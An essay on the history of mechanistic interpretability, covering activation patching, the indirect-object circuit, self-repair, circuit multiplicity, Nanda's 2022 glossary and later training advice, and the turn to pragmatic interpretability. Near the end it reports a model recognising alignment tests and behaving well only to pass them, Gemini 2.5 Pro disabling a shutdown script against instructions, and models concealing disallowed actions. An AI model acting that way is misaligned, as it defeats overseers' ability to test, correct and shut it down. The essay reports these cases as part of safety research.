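Nanda writes that the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), introduced activation patching. That paper credits causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, and an earlier application of it to language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", set a neuron to the value it would take if "nurse" were "man", and measured the change in the odds of "he" against "she". This is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. They did the same with attention heads, and in GPT-2 Small changing just 10 heads had as much effect on one test of gender bias as changing all 144. Zhang and Nanda cite this work, so Nanda's later account of the history is better than the glossary's. *PatchLens* (2026), which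 explains the technique to non-experts with the same Eiffel Tower example, also presents it as causal mediation analysis.

Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. Nanda suspected that noise might push a model into states it never normally reaches, and his experiments with Zhang gave this some support. With noise, patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL produced a clear peak around layer 16, apparently where the model recalls facts. When they replaced the subject with a different one, the peak largely disappeared.

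### Twenty-six heads for one name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary", the indirect object. Over many such sentences, the right name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 attention heads in seven classes.

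| Class of head | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the token after the first " John" | records that " John" came before |
| Duplicate token | the second " John" | signals that this name has appeared already |
| Induction | the second " John" | gives the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | " to" | brings the signal to the end and turns the name movers away from " John" |
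| Name mover | " to" | attends to " Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | " to" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | " to" | takes over if the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name using both its identity and its position in the sentence, and position has the larger effect. Nanda had predicted that the model would learn to boost the correct name rather than suppress the repeated one.

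To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. All these tests left the MLP layers in place. Removing every MLP layer after the first destroyed the behaviour, so the circuit describes how information moves between positions but does not explain what the MLPs contribute.

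The circuit supported a prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating " Mary" should cause errors. When "Mary had a good day" was inserted in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of " John" did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

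### Weights against interventions

Nanda calls reverse engineering the weights the "gold-standard" of evidence, though he notes that it is laborious. He considers causal interventions slightly less rigorous but much easier to scale, and still strong evidence when done well. He uses this circuit to illustrate their limits: patching shows that the S-inhibition heads write something that redirects the name movers, but not which feature they write.

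A good reason to prefer weights is that they determine what a head would do with any input, while a patching result applies only to the prompts the researcher tried. Wang and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for the name movers. When they fed names through the heads' output-value matrices and the unembedding, the same name came out among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They ran out of time to do a comparable check on the duplicate-token heads, so the evidence isn't equally strong across the circuit.

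But weights alone can't be the standard either, because a researcher needs to run the model to tell interference weights apart from the connections that matter. I expect a good explanation of a head to need the weights to show what it can do and interventions to show when that makes a difference.

Nanda also accepts the criticism that this work is "streetlight interpretability", meaning that researchers chose the task because it was easy. The task has a logical solution, two clear candidate answers and an obvious corrupted prompt, and researchers can generate thousands of examples from templates. He expected other tasks to be notably harder, but thought the field would learn from easy ones first.

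Even on this task, patching can miss important components. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time and scored them by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. The results also depend on the direction of patching. The glossary's recipe copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising can miss components that only work together. If a later component needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, whereas noising A alone breaks it. Noising can miss components that have a substitute. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, because B still works, whereas denoising A alone restores it.

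### Negative heads and backups

The circuit left two puzzles, one of which was why a model would have heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues including Nanda, gave a more exact account of head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism. The same mechanism would also produce what the glossary calls anti-induction heads, which attend like induction heads but suppress the token they attend to, and which Nanda couldn't explain in 2022.

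Negative heads make circuits hard to score, even when researchers know what those heads do. A researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and leaves out all the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the full behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda still called this "an unsolved problem" in 2024.

The other puzzle was self-repair. Knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues and Nanda guessed that the cause was dropout, randomly zeroing activations during training, which would favor models with backup heads. Nanda noted at the time that backup heads had allegedly appeared in GPT-Neo, whose training didn't use dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues then found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model also trained without dropout, so dropout may encourage self-repair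 but can't be necessary for it.

Copy suppression offers a partial explanation of self-repair that doesn't require any component to serve as a backup. If a name mover stops predicting " Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less and it partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this accounts for 39% of self-repair in one narrow task. Whatever its cause, self-repair can make an ablation seriously understate a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups restore about 0.7 of a lost effect, in which case an ablation shows only about 0.3 of it.

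### From heads back to features

In 2025, Anthropic researchers returned to the glossary's first definition with attribution graphs, described in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate a model's MLP layers, then traced which of its learned features influenced which others on a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas as an intermediate step before answering " Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became " Sacramento".

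These graphs identify the intermediate steps, which head-level patching often can't. But the researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original method also took attention patterns as given. That omits the interesting part of induction, since on Nanda's account nearly all the computation goes into determining where to attend.

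Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise comparisons between methods with the benchmark *MIB*. One half of it scores how well a method finds a small circuit that preserves a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of attribution patching got the best average results. Attribution patching is a fast approximation that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. A shared score helps researchers choose a method, but a high score doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that could achieve it.

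### One behaviour, many circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative circuits. After finding one subgraph of GPT-2 that performs the indirect-object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. This gave them two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each of which picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations of a behaviour.

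The subgraphs clearly exist, but it is less clear whether the intact model uses both. Zeroing over 95% of the edges puts the network in a state that never occurs in practice, and an optimiser may be able to build a solution there that plays no part in normal operation. In the paper's own results, removing only the first subgraph reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second subgraph's edges remained. If the two subgraphs were self-contained mechanisms running in parallel, accuracy should have stayed higher.

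In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much explanations vary when analysts make different reasonable choices. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale ran circuit discovery on the same model and task under 15,840 combinations of published settings, and turned each usable circuit into a standard statement about where the behaviour happens and how spread out it is. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

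Some of that disagreement comes from size, because circuits of 10 and 5,000 edges will get different descriptions. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the method does find something, but not reliably enough for an auditor. Agreeing on one metric, as Nanda recommends with logit difference, still leaves disagreement at 59.4%. The grid includes every published setting, even ones an experienced researcher might avoid, so two careful analysts would probably disagree less often.

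Bayat Makou and colleagues got a more reassuring result on a copying task much like induction, in which the model sees A B C D and later has to follow A B C with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Mahale tested for this kind of equivalence on the indirect-object task and didn't find it. The tasks, models and discovery methods differ, so both results can be right. Induction may also be a cleaner case, as it was in 2022.

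Agreement between circuits isn't sufficient either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task but also turn up for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are more specific to a task but recur less across its examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that if a set of prompts mixes two tasks that the model handles differently, discovery methods can merge both mechanisms into one circuit that still scores as faithful. Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small groups of neurons exhaustively and found that alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and rarer when it had high confidence.

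The indirect-object task allows a stricter test. GPT-2 Small chooses the wrong name in about a quarter of the sentences with an extra " Mary", and a circuit that explains the model should get the same sentences wrong. Researchers could run both of Chen and colleagues' subgraphs on those sentences and compare their errors with the full model's, sentence by sentence. A subgraph that always chose the right name would solve the task without explaining how GPT-2 Small does it.

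## How the glossary was used to train researchers, and what replaced it

GPT-2 Small runs in a free online notebook, so people can experiment on it without a large laboratory. In late 2022 Nanda wanted many more people to do this. The glossary was one of several things he published for that purpose, and he didn't treat it as the most important.

### The 2022 materials

On 25 December 2022, four days after the glossary, Nanda published *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide to using everything else. He apologised for linking mostly to his own work, explaining that few people were making teaching materials for such a small field. A newcomer who followed the guide would have taken these steps:

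1. Fill any gaps in general machine learning with the help of *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Jess Smith. The test was to write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits.
2. Learn how a transformer works in enough detail to reason about which algorithms it can carry out.
3. Learn TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for loading a language model, inspecting its activations and editing them. Callum McDougall had written tutorials for it, and the test was to understand 80% of the solutions.
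4. Optionally, read the glossary. The test was to follow the gist of most of it and have a rough idea of what 80% of its sections were for.

From there Nanda offered three routes. The default was to pick a paper, replicate its experiments and then extend them. The second was to choose a problem from his *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which grades problems by difficulty. He told beginners to stick to grades A and B because their sense of what should be easy would be "wildly, wildly miscalibrated". The third was to read around the field, using his annotated list of favourite papers and his video walkthroughs of three of them, and looking up unfamiliar terms in the glossary. Whichever route people took, he wanted them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on models. He also gave a talk, *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,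 which he described as partly an advertisement for the problem list.

Nanda also wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research. Participants were to watch his one-hour video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens demonstration, copy its code into a notebook and start on a problem, returning to the teaching materials only when they got stuck. Anyone who didn't want to code could use Neuroscope, his website showing the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in various models, to guess what a neuron responds to.

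Both guides give the glossary a smaller role than its own introduction does. The first guide lists reading it through as an optional fourth step. In the weekend version, Nanda recommends looking up terms as they come up and reading a section in full only if it's very relevant to the project.

### Evidence of use

Readers responded to the glossary warmly and sometimes in detail. One commented under the announcement that it had saved them a great deal of time getting into the field and understanding its core papers. Another pointed out that its terms for patching no longer matched those in a later post by Nanda. A third questioned the definition of "features as neurons", asking whether each feature should correspond to a neuron, rather than each neuron to a feature, since some neurons might only do intermediate calculations. The reply was that intermediate steps should mostly count as features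 too. There are only a few such comments, but the corrections suggest that some readers studied the entries closely.

Teachers also relied on the glossary. Stefan Heimersheim, who later wrote the patching advice with Nanda, gave a one-hour talk whose event page, *Mechanistic Interpretability Demo*, recommends the glossary for its "excellent explanations for most terms" and directs people who don't yet know what a transformer is to other introductions. Bereska and Gavves, in their 2024 review of the field, list Nanda's posts among the most accessible introductions, though this recommends his writing in general more than the glossary.

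Some learners mention his videos instead of the glossary. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), a learner's blog post, recommends his "What is a Transformer?" series for a deeper understanding of the architecture. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, wrote that they had been learning about the subject since coming across one of his videos. These accounts suggest that learners didn't usually start with the glossary, though two accounts can't establish which format worked best.

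None of this shows how many people would have entered the field without the glossary. People who opened it and gave up are unlikely to have written about it, and those who stayed often used several of Nanda's materials together, so nobody can separate their effects. The field was also growing for other reasons. The glossary came out three weeks after ChatGPT, when interest in language models was rising everywhere. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that there was already a lot of excitement when he joined the field, though it was tiny. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast in July 2025, said it had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. It could have grown this much whether the glossary mattered a lot or hardly at all. The evidence best supports the modest claim that the glossary saved time for people who already wanted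 to learn the subject.

### What took over

For definitions, newcomers now have longer and better-referenced surveys. These include Bereska and Gavves's review and a 2024 overview of techniques by Ferrando and colleagues, which Nanda's 2025 guide recommends as a reference rather than something to read in full. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers what the field has yet to solve. Nanda is one of its more than 20 authors, who come from about a dozen organisations, but he warns newcomers not to defer to the paper too much, because opinionated researchers wrote their own sections and often disagree. The glossary also mixed exposition with opinion, though all the opinions were Nanda's.

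Learners now do much of their looking up with language models. In the 2025 guide, Nanda advises them to give a model the relevant paper, ask it questions and have it set exercises. He also advises them to explain each technique back to the model and ask for criticism, pretending that someone else wrote the explanation so that the model is less likely to flatter them. An answer to the learner's exact confusion is often more useful than a general definition, but other readers can find and report mistakes in a published definition, as they did with the glossary. A beginner who gets a wrong answer in a private chat may never find out. Nanda suggests asking several models the same question and comparing the answers, which helps less if the models make the same mistake.

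By 2025 Nanda's working definition of mechanistic interpretability had also changed, from reverse engineering to any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals. A reader asked whether "mechanistic" still required causal evidence, such as showing that changing a feature changes the behaviour. Nanda replied that the definition had "somewhat drifted" and that he now treated using internals and being rigorous as separate. Under this definition, training a simple classifier on activations to find out what a model represents counts as mechanistic interpretability, even if it doesn't reverse engineer any of the computation.

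Nanda revised his annotated paper list, a guide to reading order, in 2024. He tells newcomers to skim the summaries, choose a few papers to explore and read at least one carefully from start to finish.

The 2025 guide replaced *Concrete Steps* and sets much tighter limits on preparation. Learners spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks, changing project after each sprint unless the work looks really promising. Nanda thinks academic types often make the mistake of spending months reading papers before writing any code. When a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area, Nanda answered that many applicants to his mentoring stream at MATS, a research training programme, try a small project over a weekend. He expected this to teach them more about whether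 the work suits them than a lot of reading would.

This seems a long way from the glossary's offer of a map that newcomers could read from the top. The change in Nanda's advice is smaller than that comparison suggests, because he was already telling people in 2022 to experiment as they read. What he changed was the test of being ready. In *Concrete Steps* the test for the glossary was a rough grasp of its table of contents. The 2025 guide asks learners to be able to code four techniques on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small:

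- activation patching
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations
- the use of sparse autoencoders
- finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model

For most people the newer advice is probably better. An experiment on a small model takes minutes, and a surprising result can expose a misunderstanding that reading would not. But people who read little may not know which lines of work the field has dropped. To help them, Nanda lists past fads, including interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, which he had done himself, and finding circuits of attention heads, as in the indirect-object study. He still thinks the patching techniques are worth learning, but says that after finding such a circuit "there wasn't really a 'what next?'" The hackathon guide had recommended both kinds of project to beginners, so someone working only from the 2022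 materials could easily start on research that Nanda now discourages.

### What newcomers should aim at

In 2022 Nanda's ideal was full reverse engineering. By July 2025 he was telling Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives important behaviour, plus a very long tail of increasingly obscure heuristics. A researcher can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but not when trying to guarantee that a model is safe.

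His team made this its policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues propose that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, then choose a proxy task that can be measured on current models and would show progress towards that goal. Much of their argument comes from their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They had often measured success by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but they came to think that they didn't know what a better score meant and that they had learned far more from trying to use the autoencoders.

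They give the example of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for tying research to objective tasks. The case is a good argument for measuring usefulness, but subtracting the vector only partly corrected for the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate.

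The DeepMind team's other main example did not involve studying the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, which answered their question, so they ended the investigation.

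Under this policy, Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't consider GPT-2 Small, the glossary's main example, a useful setting for research by default, because its quirks may not carry over to leading models. They hold projects on models like it to a higher standard. Nanda still recommends GPT-2 Small for practising techniques.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. The team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder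 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

The two laboratories reached similar policies for partly different reasons. DeepMind's shutdown investigation succeeded because the model wrote down what it was considering. Lindsey expects models to do this less often, which would make simple outside methods weaker and internal ones more necessary. Even then, a reliable detector for hidden intentions would meet much of the need without requiring researchers to understand everything inside a model.

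The best reason to keep pursuing full understanding is that a detector can miss what it wasn't designed to find. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that even if people understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda agrees that interpretability can't provide certainty, but doesn't think any other kind of safety research can either. He would combine several imperfect safeguards so that each catches some of what the others miss. This works if the safeguards fail independently. But a deceptive model that understood its safeguards might get past several of them in the same way, and a full account of its computations would be most valuable in that case.

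Others object to how pragmatic researchers choose their projects. A commenter under the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, so asking scientists to justify work by its likely impact may steer them away from the most important discoveries. The DeepMind researchers accept that this might be true and think some researchers should follow their curiosity. But they also think researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it. They advise setting a time limit, often about two weeks, and then deliberately deciding whether to continue.

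*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the sharper criticism that interpretability methods take extra effort, yet pragmatists compare them with black-box methods, which ignore a model's internals and don't require that effort. Work then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had partly anticipated this by arguing that a task can measure understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team relying on black-box methods came second. The study tests whether people have learned something true about a model, but a team can name the goal without knowing how the model pursues it, so the criticism still holds for anyone who wants to know the mechanism.

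The pragmatists have achieved more so far, since their methods have corrected a real safety test. If Goodfire's neuron results hold up, the ambitious side may have better units to work with than it did in 2022. AI agents wrote the descriptions in that work, which weakens the old objection that no group of people could label so many parts but doesn't address Nanda's objection about the long tail.

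Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people are still working full time on trying to reverse-engineer models, and names Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq among them. The estimate isn't limited to people who reject the pragmatic approach, because the category's listed outputs include a review of circuits research by Lindsey, Nanda and others.

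Newcomers don't have to choose between the two kinds of work in their first month, because both need the same basic skills. They choose when they start their first serious project. The DeepMind team was advising the next person deciding what to work on, and assumed that too many people were already doing basic science. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. If other groups follow, the next researcher may contribute more by working on full understanding.
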